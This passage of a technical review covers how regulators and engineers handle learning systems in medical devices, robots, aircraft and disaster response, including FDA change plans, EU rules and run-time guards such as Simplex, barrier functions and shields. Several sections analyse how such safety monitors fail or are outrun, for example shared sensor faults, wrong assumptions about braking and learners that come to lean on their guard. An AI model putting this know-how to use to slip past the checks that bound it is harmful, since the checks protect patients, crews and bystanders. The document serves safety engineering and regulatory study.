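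There is a good case that this agent has not been modified in the legal sense. A maker needs a new application when it changes the device, for example its design, in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This agent was designed from the start to write and read notes. A patient's records also change a program's output, and no one calls that a new device. If each new note were a modification, the maker would have to apply thousands of times a year or describe every possible note in its plan.

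However, the legal test is a change's effect on safety, and a note can affect safety as much as a change of weights can. If only weights counted, a maker could avoid the rules by storing everything the system learns in a text file. The FDA's description of continuous updates, in which a device "adapts to new data during its use", would fit the agent on the ward quite well.

It seems sensible to treat the rules for what the agent may store and how it may use its notes separately from the notes themselves. The rules belong to the design, so changing them would be a modification. Storing notes under those rules would be normal operation, provided that the maker had tested the agent with the kinds of notes it was likely to accumulate, including wrong ones. Such testing is hard because an agent's notes can contain almost anything a person could write, whereas the walking robot that adapted to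 a 5 kg load stored only a short list of numbers. If the maker collected useful notes from one hospital and copied them to all the others, this would look much more like an update than normal operation.

### How many devices have a plan

The FDA had authorised over 1,247 devices with AI or machine learning by mid-2025, up from fewer than 100 in 2018, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Most do not seem to have a change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 (16.7%) of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology.

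The study breaks the plans down by specialty and country but does not show how many allow automatic learning, and probably few or none did. When the FDA issued its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. A plan for such a device allows the maker's staff to retrain the locked system and release the result.

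Uptake may be low for reasons other than makers disliking the idea. The plans are optional, and a maker that wants to add one to a device already on sale has to make a new application. A maker that expects to improve a product only once in three years may prefer to apply when the change is ready. The 2024 figures also predate most of the experience with the final guidance.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes a real change made under such a plan. The maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs with no known cause), updated its locked model. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of those without it that it clears). No patient could appear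 in both the training and the test data. Before release, the maker also had to show that the new version was not appreciably worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients. This was central retraining with a new version for everyone, which is quite different from a device learning by itself at the bedside.

Other countries may follow. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has completed its document on how regulators can adopt change plans, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

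### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar idea. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have to put such a system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling it and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after sale, or to its performance, does not count as substantial if the provider determined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will keep meeting the requirements as it changes.

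The American statute covers planned changes to any medical device and doesn't mention AI or learning. The European article is written for learning systems and covers many fields besides medicine, but it gives much less detail than the FDA does about what a good plan contains. The FDA reviews each plan, whereas for many of the uses that the European Act classes as high-risk, the provider does the assessment itself. In those cases, nobody outside the company may have checked whether the range of changes it set in advance was narrow enough to limit the system in practice.

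Robots sold as machinery also come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. It has special rules for machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone steps in front of it. The manufacturer must have these systems assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised for this work. It cannot certify them itself, even if it follows a recognised standard.

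The regulation also prohibits a machine with self-evolving behaviour from acting outside its defined task and movement space. This is a global safety limit in the sense used here, because it holds whatever the machine has learned. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from the ways it intends the behaviour to evolve. The machine must be able to record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and these records must be kept for a year. A separate log of interventions and new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload. An investigator could use these records to find out which version was running when someone was hurt, though a list of versions is of limited use if the weights change between uploads.

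The scope of the term "self-evolving" is unclear. On a narrow reading, it covers only machines whose behaviour changes while they are in use. This would exclude a camera system that recognises people with a frozen network, since it always treats the same image in the same way. The narrow reading is the more natural one, and a legislator who wanted to include every trained model could have written "machine learning".

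On a broad reading of the rule, the behaviour of any trained network evolved by itself, because it came from data rather than an engineer's specification. Supporters of this reading can argue that the rule's purpose applies even when the weights are frozen, since an outside assessor is useful because nobody can trace those weights to a requirement. It would be odd to let a manufacturer certify its own opaque person detector just because the detector has stopped learning.

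On the narrow reading, a manufacturer can avoid the outside assessment by freezing its system, so it has a reason to freeze it even where learning would make the machine safer. On the broad reading, it needs the assessment either way, and learning adds only whatever extra evidence the assessor demands. A manufacturer that is unsure which reading applies would be wise to assume the broad one, since selling a machine without a required assessment is worse than paying for one it did not need.

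### Changes that nobody foresaw

The most obvious weakness of a change plan is that its author has to foresee the changes, while local adaptation is most useful when something unexpected happens. The FDA asks for specific changes, and it believes most changes to the purposes a device is sold for would be hard to judge in advance.

Part of the reply is that a plan has to foresee the change to the device, not its cause. A manufacturer can state in the plan that it will retrain the model whenever accuracy on recent patients falls below a set level, and the FDA gives data drift as an example of a trigger for retraining. Accuracy may fall because of a new virus, a different brand of sensor or a change in how doctors refer patients, and the same retraining and tests may deal with all of them. This works as long as the type of input and the meaning of the right answer stay the same.

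Having a plan also doesn't make it harder to get approval for changes outside it. The maker applies in the usual way and can ask to extend its plan at the same time. It may find this easier with a plan, because it already has agreed methods for much of the testing. If a plan covers eight of the ten changes a product turns out to need, the regulator has eight fewer applications to review and more time for the other two.

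Neither reply helps in an emergency. A damaged aircraft has seconds to adapt and a rescue robot may have an hour, which is too little time to collect a test set, even for a change the plan allows. In these cases the designer can only approve a range of behaviour in advance and rely on a mechanism to keep the machine within it. A guardrail on automatic updates is already a step in this direction.

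Makers could respond by writing broader plans. A promise to "improve performance with new data" would cover nearly any change, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from it. The FDA says that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. Tying the breadth of a plan to the quality of the tests seems right. It also means that broad plans best suit devices for which good test data are easy to collect, such as programs that read common types of scan. A robot that helps one person out of bed is much less suited to a broad plan, because good test data for it are hard to collect.

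### Small changes that add up

A plan can also fail when each change is harmless but their sum is not. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes the general concern, which is that an algorithm that continues to learn could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. Suppose that a patient monitor detects 95% of emergencies, and its plan allows each new version to be up to one percentage point worse than the last in return for fewer false alarms. After n updates the lowest permitted sensitivity is

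95% − n × 1%

After ten updates, the monitor may miss 15% of emergencies, three times as many as at the start, even though every version passed its test.

The remedy is to compare each version with the original, so that sensitivity could never fall below 94%. The FDA asks for comparisons with both the original device and the last modified version, and in its patient monitor example the permitted loss is relative to the original. A guardrail should also limit the total change from the original. If a recommended setting could move by 1% a night, it could shift by about 35% in a month if every step went in the same direction, whereas a limit of 5% from the authorised version would cap the total shift permanently.

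Comparing a new version with the original is a weaker safeguard when the patients change. Suppose the original monitor detected 95% of emergencies at approval but detects only 88% among today's older and sicker patients. A new version that also detects 88% would pass, because it is no worse than the original on the same data. The plan therefore also needs an absolute minimum. Fibresolve's update, for example, had to reach the targets set for the original device.

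Chance also accumulates. If a test has a 5% probability of passing a version that is in fact unacceptable, and a maker puts ten such versions through it, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Software that retrains itself every night could produce ten bad versions within weeks, while a company that updates once a year might never produce that many. The nightly versions would also be tested on the same cases repeatedly, so those that pass would increasingly be ones that happen to suit these cases. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. The best way is to test on new cases, but a single hospital has few of them and a single home has even fewer.

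A plan with five optional changes allows 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a maker is unlikely to have tried all of them before approval. The FDA therefore wants the maker to test the whole device after each change and to consider the changes in aggregate. Even so, ten updates could each make the monitor's alarms slightly harder to interpret without affecting its sensitivity or its rate of false alarms. The protocol's tests don't measure how easy the alarms are to interpret, so they would miss this problem, though a nurse might notice it.

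Some changes would accumulate even without a plan. In the United States, a maker does not need a new application for a change too small to affect safety significantly. It documents the change itself, and the FDA's guidance does not cover plans for such changes. A version changed under a plan may therefore have a better record of its changes than one changed only in small, unreported steps.

The starting point can move too. Makers bring most devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, the predicate. Under Section 515C, only the version from before the planned changes may serve as the predicate, so a competitor cannot compare its product with one that has already drifted. But once the maker obtains a new clearance for the changed version, that version can become a predicate. The FDA will want to know how the device performs at that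 point, though it does not intend to review the changes made under the plan again. Losses could therefore still build up over several clearances, but only at the pace of formal applications, and with a regulator looking at current performance each time.

For a maker of frozen systems, these remedies mostly require discipline. It has to keep the original version, buy new test data and refuse releases that fall below the minimum. A system that learns on its own would have to do the same without human supervision, and often enough to keep up with its own changes.

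## The case for letting a system learn behind an independent guard

A change plan requires a person or software to test each new version before it goes into use. Engineers who work on run-time assurance want to make that test unnecessary by placing a run-time guard between the learning controller (the learner) and the motors. The guard applies the same check to every command, whichever version of the learner sent it, then passes the safe commands and replaces the rest. If this works, the learner can change overnight or, like the network on the NF-15B, many times a second, without anyone having to approve the result.

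### Verifying the guard instead of the learner

An ordinary flight controller has to fly the aircraft well and keep it from crashing, and engineers have to verify the software that does both. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, assigns performance to the learner and has a separate guard enforce a short list of safety limits. Because the guard doesn't have to fly well, it can be simple enough for conventional verification. Verifying it gets no harder as the learner grows more complex, and engineers don't have to verify it again when the learner changes.

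A test of a guard that caps the walking robot's motor force would apply to both version A and version B. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) likewise argues that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture around it keeps that behavior from affecting safety.

That holds only if the guard never misses anything. A rough estimate of the accident rate is

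accident rate = dangerous commands per hour × share of them that the guard misses

If a learner sends one dangerous command every 100 hours and the guard misses one in 10,000, there will be one accident per million hours. If the learner then picks up a bad habit and sends a dangerous command every hour, the rate rises to one accident per 10,000 hours, even though the guard is no worse. Hobbs and colleagues accept something like this, since they intend the guard to add confidence, not to replace the need for some confidence in the learner. A regulator who approves a guard would therefore also need to limit how often the learner may depend on it.

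### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. Simplex combines an unverified advanced controller with a simple fallback controller and a decision module that monitors the system and switches between the two controllers. Engineers certify the fallback controller and the decision module in advance.

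Suppose that a learner flies a drone towards a wall at 10 m/s. The fallback controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², until the drone hovers. It takes 0.2 seconds from the moment the monitor detects a problem until the braking starts. If v is the speed, τ the delay and a the braking, the drone needs

vτ + v²/(2a) = 10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 m

to stop. The monitor measures the distance to the wall many times a second and repeats this calculation for the current speed. As long as the drone has more room than it needs, the learner's commands go through unchanged. When the two distances are equal, the decision module switches to the fallback controller. (A real guard would add a margin, because the learner might accelerate during the delay.)

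The monitor therefore has to act well before anything goes wrong. At 10 m/s and 5 m from the wall, the drone has not hit anything, but no controller could prevent the crash. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from there, always keeps the system in permitted states. The switching rule has to keep the system in recoverable states, which are only some of the permitted ones.

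The fallback controller also needs somewhere safe to take the machine. A drone can hover and a car can stop. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air, and a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

Finally, the designer has to decide when the learner gets control back. In an "unlatched" design, this happens as soon as the drone has enough room again. The learner may then accelerate towards the wall and the fallback controller brake again, so that the drone jerks back and forth and wears out its motors. A "latched" design keeps the fallback controller in control until a separate condition is met, such as the drone having hovered for two seconds or an operator having looked at the problem.

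Engineers can calculate the recoverable states of simple machines in advance. For complicated machines, the guard can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every step of operation and check that it ends safely. Simulation is easier to adapt to changes because engineers only have to update its numbers, but its predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

A fallback controller that has to do more than brake can also be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. In one simulated case, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The proof depends on the checks and on the aircraft model they use.

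### An aviation standard for guards

Aviation already has an ASTM standard for this kind of design. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) presents run-time assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", the tracing and testing that DO-178C requires. It applies to aircraft systems in general, while the first version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft.

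Like Simplex, ASTM F3269 uses a monitor, a switch and a recovery function to guard a function that was not developed to aerospace standards. It also explains how to set the safe boundaries and judge which hazards the guard covers. According to the standard's scope, the parts of the guard must meet the assurance level assigned by a safety assessment. If a failure could be catastrophic, engineers would build the guard to level A, while the learner could have a lower assurance level or none.

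This could matter in Europe, because EASA will at first keep machine learning out of levels A and B. If the agency agreed to the division, a conventional guard could be held to the high level and the learned part to C or D. An FAA employee helped write the paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues that explains the thinking behind the revised standard, but this does not commit the FAA to accepting such a design. An applicant still has to convince the authority that the guard covers the hazards that matter.

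### Barrier conditions and shields

Simplex gives control either to the learner or to the fallback controller. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. The designer chooses a function h of the system's state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside, so that the safe set is h(x) ≥ 0. The guard then accepts only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero and may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts inside the safe set never leaves it. When the learner proposes an action that breaks the condition, the guard substitutes the nearest one that satisfies it.

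For the drone, let h be the distance to a line one metre in front of the wall, and let α be 0.5 per second. The drone may approach the line at up to 10 m/s when it is 20 m away and up to 2 m/s when it is 4 m away, and it must not go past the line. If it follows this limit from 20 m, it must initially brake at α × 10 = 5 m/s², its maximum. With a larger α, the guard would sometimes require harder braking than the drone can deliver, and the guarantee would fail. Designers therefore have to choose h and α so that a permitted action always exists. They also need an h that sensors can measure, which rules out limits that can't be expressed as physical quantities.

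A shield does a similar job for a system that chooses among separate actions, such as "wait" or "turn left". It needs a model that lists the states each action could lead to. Suppose a hospital delivery robot must never be in a lift doorway while the doors close. The designer marks that state as forbidden, then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked one, such as a slippery ramp that ends in the doorway. The designer repeats the second step until no new states qualify. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state and lets the learner choose among the rest.

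### When the wind weakens the brakes

All these guards contain facts about the world, and those facts can be wrong in a particular place. Suppose a tailwind reduces the drone's braking from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s². At 10 m/s it now needs

2 + 10²/(2 × 4) = 14.5 m

A guard that switches to the fallback controller 12 m from the wall acts too late. The drone travels 2 m during the delay, brakes over the remaining 10 m and hits the wall at √(100 − 2 × 4 × 10) ≈ 4.5 m/s. The guard's code is correct, and an assessor may have traced every line, but it assumes a braking rate that the drone can reach only in calmer air.

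The designer could set the guard for the strongest wind. If that wind might cut braking to 2 m/s², the guard would have to act at 27 m. In a courtyard 30 m long, the learner would then control the drone at full speed for only the first 3 m, even on a still day.

The guard could instead estimate the braking in flight, but then it adapts too, and engineers have to verify the estimator as well. A compromise is to let the estimate lengthen the 12 m but never shorten it. An estimate that is too pessimistic then only reduces performance, but one that fails to account for the wind still causes a crash.

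*Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (2024) combines a barrier guard with an estimate of outside disturbances. The researchers tested it on a one-tenth-scale car while the car was still learning. The car's battery was too small for it to learn everything on the track, so they first trained it in a simulator that ignored collisions. On the track, the car struggled to learn a safe policy without the guard, which shows that a guard can help a system learn as well as restrict it.

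### A filter that adjusts to the load on a car

Xiao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, built a barrier guard that adjusts to conditions such as friction or a load. In simulation, they trained networks to predict a car's next movement from its present state, the proposed action and a short list of numbers describing the conditions. Another network inferred this list from the car's recent movements, much as the walking robot with the 5 kg load did. They then adjusted these networks with real driving data, using 0.1% as much as they had used in simulation. After that, the weights stayed fixed. Every 0.05 seconds, the guard chose the action closest to the policy's for which the predicted movement met the barrier condition with a margin for error.

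Under their theorem, the car never leaves the safe set if the margin is large enough and several assumptions hold. Errors in the predicted movement and in the inferred conditions must stay below fixed bounds for every state, action and condition. A small change in the inputs must cause at most a proportionally small change in the movement, for both the real car and the learned model. The effect of an action must be proportional to its size, and an action that satisfies the guard's condition must exist. The theorem as printed subtracts the margin, which would loosen that condition, but the guard itself adds it, as the argument requires. The researchers acknowledge that exact error bounds are hard to obtain, though real data allow a statistical estimate. An unfamiliar load could push the error past such an estimate.

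The experiment used a one-tenth-scale car that had to drive past an obstacle to a goal, sometimes while dragging a box or a chair it had not trained with. The table gives the safety rates, where 1.00 means no violations. The policy in the last column had no guard and had only been penalized for collisions during training.

| Load | Guard adjusted with real data | Guard without real data | Training penalty only |
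|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Box | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Chair | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The adjusted guard did much better than the alternatives, but the car achieved the theorem's guaranteed rate of 1.00 only with the chair, so the theorem's conditions cannot all have held in the other tests. The rate was lowest with no load, even though the researchers had collected the real data from an unloaded car. The paper's headline claim of a 300% increase in safety matches the result with the chair, while the increase with the box was 80%. But with the chair, the guarded car reached its goal only 80% of the time, compared with 100% for the policy with no guard. Xiao and colleagues do not report the number of runs.

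Much of the benefit came from the small amount of real data. Averaged over the three loads, the safety rate was 0.33 with only the training penalty, 0.50 with a guard built purely in simulation and 0.88 with the guard adjusted using the real data. This suggests that makers should measure how a machine behaves at a new site before installing a guard there.

### A shield that adjusts its own margin

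Kwon and colleagues use their refitted coefficients in a shield for simulated robots. When a robot comes near an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It subtracts an allowance for prediction error, based on its recent errors, and chooses at random among the safest actions that still pass. If none passes, it takes the one with the best score.

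Their theorem limits the long-run share of steps with a violation to

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the allowance and ε is the long-run share of steps at which the shield finds no safe action. The researchers set δ at 2%. If a safe action always exists, the theorem still permits 20 violations in 1,000 steps. If none exists at 5% of steps, the limit rises to 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.9%. This is a limit on expected cost, so it promises much less than a barrier condition that holds at every moment.

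The theorem assumes that the error allowance stays reliable as the robot moves, that the robot can sense the obstacles that matter, and that the shield samples enough actions to find a safe one if one exists. It also assumes that hidden conditions, such as friction and mass, stay constant during each run. For the first 100 steps of a run, the shield has no error allowance because it is still collecting the data to calculate one, so the protection is weakest just after the conditions change.

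In tests with conditions outside the training range, the shield combined with a safer training method balanced reward and violations better than six existing methods. Across the eight combinations of robot and task, runs took 5% to 45% longer to compute than with the basic policy. All the tests were in simulation.

### Safe limits on the weights

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, limit the learner itself. They argue that a shield can hide the fact that the learner has forgotten how to behave safely. Before learning resumes, their method calculates a range for each weight, with a proof that any network within these ranges still acts safely in its original task. After each learning step, the software moves any weight that has left its range back to the edge. NASA's engineers also capped the weights on the NF-15B, but without such a proof.

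The proof uses the probabilities that the network assigns to its possible actions. If M is the largest number of safe actions in any dangerous state, the safe actions must have a combined probability above M/(1 + M). If M is three, their combined probability must be above three-quarters. At least one safe action then has a probability above a quarter, and every unsafe action has a probability below a quarter, so the most probable action is safe.

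The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, with at least one safe action in every dangerous state. Someone must have labelled the unsafe actions. The original policy must already be safe by the required margin, and the deployed system must always take its most probable action.

The researchers tested SafeAdapt in small grid worlds. In one, an agent learns to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then learns to cross a second lake with the holes in different places. After ordinary retraining on the second lake, the agent avoided the holes on 10% of runs when it returned to the first. An existing method that discourages changes to important weights raised this to 60%, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100%. All three methods mastered the second lake. On a larger 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt performed slightly worse on the new task.

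The guarantee covers only the first lake, so an agent could still fall into the new holes while it learns where they are. Similarly, if a care robot moved to a new flat, the guarantee would cover avoiding the stairs in the old flat but not those in the new one. The guarantee also does not cover the agent's experiments while learning, since these involve actions other than the most probable one. The method seems most useful for safety rules that apply everywhere, because local learning can't erase them if they make up the "old task". However, nobody has yet shown this for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously, which a finite list of states does not describe.

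### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The best flight evidence for a guard comes from a system in which a human takes the place of the learning software. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

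Auto GCAS is a Simplex design. It predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre, compares the path with a digital terrain map and takes over if the path would come within a safety buffer of the ground. The manoeuvre is always a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, so engineers could verify it in advance. The system returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

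The designers of the collision avoidance system put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues regard this order as critical to the system's acceptance. For instance, the system must not act during landing or refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off, which would remove the protection.

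To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The resulting rule was that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was losing about 900 feet per second, so it would drop about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

The rescue supports the claim that a guard need not know how the main controller works, since the controller here was a human pilot, whose decision-making nobody has verified. It is weaker evidence that a guard can keep a learning system safe. Pilots are trained and examined and rarely fly at the ground, so the guard seldom has to intervene, whereas a learning system that has picked up a bad habit might need it every hour. The F-16 also nearly always has empty sky above it to escape into, and many other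 machines have no equally safe place to go.

### When there is no safe fallback

A surgical robot in the middle of a cut may do more harm by stopping than by continuing. A robot lifting a frail woman out of bed can't let go of her, and freezing may leave her hanging in a painful position. It can lower her only if a bed or chair is still underneath. Even an insulin pump can suspend delivery only for a while. Hobbs and colleagues say a guard of this kind is sometimes not appropriate. The theorems do not help in these cases, because SafeAdapt's theorem assumes that a safe action exists, and the limit that Kwon and colleagues prove gets looser with every step that lacks one.

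Designers can sometimes change the task so that a safe state is always close. The lifting robot could keep the woman just above the mattress until it has a secure hold, so that it can still lower her. A surgical robot could clamp a vessel before cutting it and divide the operation into short steps, each ending at a point where a pause is harmless. This slows the work, and some operations may not divide this way.

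A surgeon or carer could also serve as the fallback if the guard gives enough warning. If a person needs five seconds to understand the situation and take over, the guard has to predict danger at least five seconds ahead. The drone would travel 50 m in that time, about four times the distance it needs to stop by itself.

### When the guard fails with the learner

A guard helps little if the same fault disables it and misleads the learner. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. That protection is lost if an operating system crash stops the monitor or the fallback controller. Running the guard on a separate computer solves that problem, but the guard and the learner may still share a sensor.

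Suppose the learner and the guard each overlook one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both overlook the same obstacle one time in a million. But if low sun blinds the guard's camera in a tenth of the cases where the learner fails, both overlook it at least one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such shared faults are common among learned components, and that duplicate computers do not prevent them. It favours guards that use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, such as a laser scanner alongside a camera.

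A guard with bad data can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. An F-16 with a faulty navigation unit might roll upside down and "pull up" into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems it depends on and does not act if one of them has failed. This is sensible when the pilot is conscious, because the pilot can fly without it. But if a learner's approval depends on its guard, the learner must stop when the guard does, which again requires a safe way to stop.

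### When the guard intervenes too often

A guard that is nearly always right can still cancel the benefit of learning. Suppose a hospital robot needs 100 seconds for a delivery with its original software and 90 seconds after learning the ward. If each intervention adds four seconds, two interventions per trip reduce the gain to two seconds, and three make the robot slower than it was before learning. A cautious guard, such as the one that acts 27 m from the wall, will intervene more often than one with accurate local facts.

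In the simulations by Kwon and colleagues, the shield ran its full check on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task. It may often have approved an action close to the policy's original choice, so these figures don't directly measure lost performance. But once the check starts, the shield selects for safety among the sampled actions, regardless of how useful they are for the task.

Interventions can also distort the learner's training. If the drone's software records the learner's command but not the guard's correction, the learner may come to associate flying at a wall with a gentle stop. It would then rely on the guard more and more, and each extra demand on the guard would raise the accident rate. Engineers can avoid this by recording the action the drone actually took and penalizing the learner for each intervention.

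Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting how often a shield triggers, because the rate can help show when a system is operating outside the conditions its guarantees cover. A regulator could also make the rate a condition of approval. If the safety case is based on one dangerous command every 100 hours and the guard records ten in that time, the maker would have to stop the learning and return to an earlier version until someone had found the cause.

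## The case for leaving adaptation to the people on the scene in disaster response

A run-time guard relies on facts about a machine's surroundings, such as how hard a drone can brake in the local wind. After an earthquake or a hurricane, nobody has those facts until someone goes in to look. Many responders and field roboticists therefore leave adaptation to people. The robot stays much as it was delivered, and a trained operator who can talk to the rest of the crew decides how to use it.

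One argument for leaving adaptation to the people on the scene is that no two disasters are alike. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) point out in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* that disasters naturally produce data unlike a model's training data, so the model may behave unpredictably. They conclude that human oversight is the only practical safeguard in the near term.

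Delay also causes deaths, possibly including nine of those at Surfside. DARPA's Triage Challenge, a three-year competition for machines that find and assess casualties, rewarded early reports. According to *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026), a team earned four points for reporting severe bleeding within a "golden" window, while treatment was still likely to prevent death, and two points for reporting it later. A retrained model that needs a week of tests would miss that window.

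Finally, responders can argue that an operator who knows the situation is a better judge of acceptable risk than someone who wrote a rule months earlier. The strength of this argument depends on who bears the risk.

### Risk to the robot, the victims and the crew

Suppose a tracked robot is exploring a collapsed car park, and under the manual's rules its operator must turn back at any slope steeper than 20 degrees so that the robot doesn't tip over. If someone is tapping on a pipe beyond such a slope, two rescuers may have to crawl in instead. If each has a 1 in 200 chance of dying there, sending them in to spare the robot adds 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 expected deaths. Few people would accept that risk to save a robot, so a sensible operator would drive on.

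The operator should be much more careful with a limit on how hard the robot may push against debris, because a slab that shifts could crush a person underneath. But the limit may also slow the search and keep the crew in an unstable building longer. A minimum height for drones also involves a trade-off. It protects helicopter crews, but at twice the height the same camera records half as much detail, so the drone may miss someone.

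It therefore seems reasonable to let operators override limits that protect only the machine, and to be stricter about those that protect people. Even the strict limits can do harm. If a trapped man will certainly die unless the robot moves a slab, a force limit meant to protect him would block the only action that could save him.

### Standard tests for response robots

The nearest thing to certification for these robots is a set of standard tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops and the standards body ASTM International publishes. NIST's *Performance of Emergency Response Robots*, a project page updated in September 2025, describes more than 50 test methods, of which more than 20 have become standards. Only one of these standards, an endurance test, is for drones.

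ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Continuous Pitch/Roll Ramp* (2020) is a typical test for response robots. Testers build a course of wooden ramps, each sloping at 15 degrees, and an operator who cannot see or hear the robot steers it around barriers 10 to 30 times. Damaging the course or getting help counts as a fault. Each group of users sets its own pass mark. ASTM International's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Capabilities* (2026), which cover turning objects with a robot arm, also leave the pass mark to users. They still assume that a remote operator is typically in control.

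NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, an older document, sets a target of 80% reliability with 80% confidence. As with failure-free flight hours, a run of successes without a failure can support such a claim. Eight in a row are enough here, because a robot that was only 80% reliable would have about a 17% chance of achieving them (0.8⁸), below the 20% that this confidence level allows. A robot that meets the target may still fail one time in five. Showing 99% reliability with the same confidence would take about 160 successes in a row. One failure in five may be acceptable for a machine that takes the first look into rubble in place of a person, but aviation requires far greater reliability.

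The standards include few checks on learning. Under NIST's guide, testers should repeat the whole set of tests after any variation in the robot's configuration. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Evaluating Response Robot Logistics* (2017) treats any manual adjustment made during testing as a new configuration. But the ramp standard says that subtler changes to the system or its software "may typically be disregarded" because they are harder to track. A robot whose steering network retrained itself overnight could therefore keep its old name and test results, even though adjusting a camera setting by hand would count as a new configuration.

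The tests do check how well people learn. The maker's expert sets the best score, and responders train towards some percentage of it. If the expert completes 20 laps in ten minutes and a firefighter completes 12, the firefighter is at 60%. Fire services can repeat the tests to see whether operators' skills, which NIST calls "very perishable", have faded. This fits the responders' view, since the operator is the part of the system that adapts.

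Most of the tests take less than an hour, and a robot can usually complete 20 to 30 of them in under a week. A fire service could therefore retest a learning robot every few months, but not between one collapsed building and the next.

### Drone flights and emergency approvals

A drone is most useful after a disaster when it can fly where its pilot cannot see it. In the United States, operators have needed case-by-case exemptions for such flights. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) describes a proposed rule, Part 108, that would make these flights routine, including for emergency support. The rule would set requirements for certifying operators, identifying drones remotely, and detecting and avoiding other aircraft.

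The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that in early December the rule was still under the government review that began in July. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a senior transport official had said the final version would stay very close to the proposal.

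The proposal would also shift some risk from drones to crews by requiring crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some airspace. A rescue helicopter with a broken transmitter might then have to avoid a drone that cannot detect it electronically. Neither Crowell & Moring nor AVweb mentions any requirement for software that learns in flight.

Article 46 of the European Union's AI Act, which RGPD's *Article 46* reproduces, says that a national authority may allow the use of a high-risk system before it has passed its conformity assessment if there are exceptional reasons, such as protecting people's lives and health. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue without undue delay. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.46* also mentions a provision for civil protection authorities in urgent situations.

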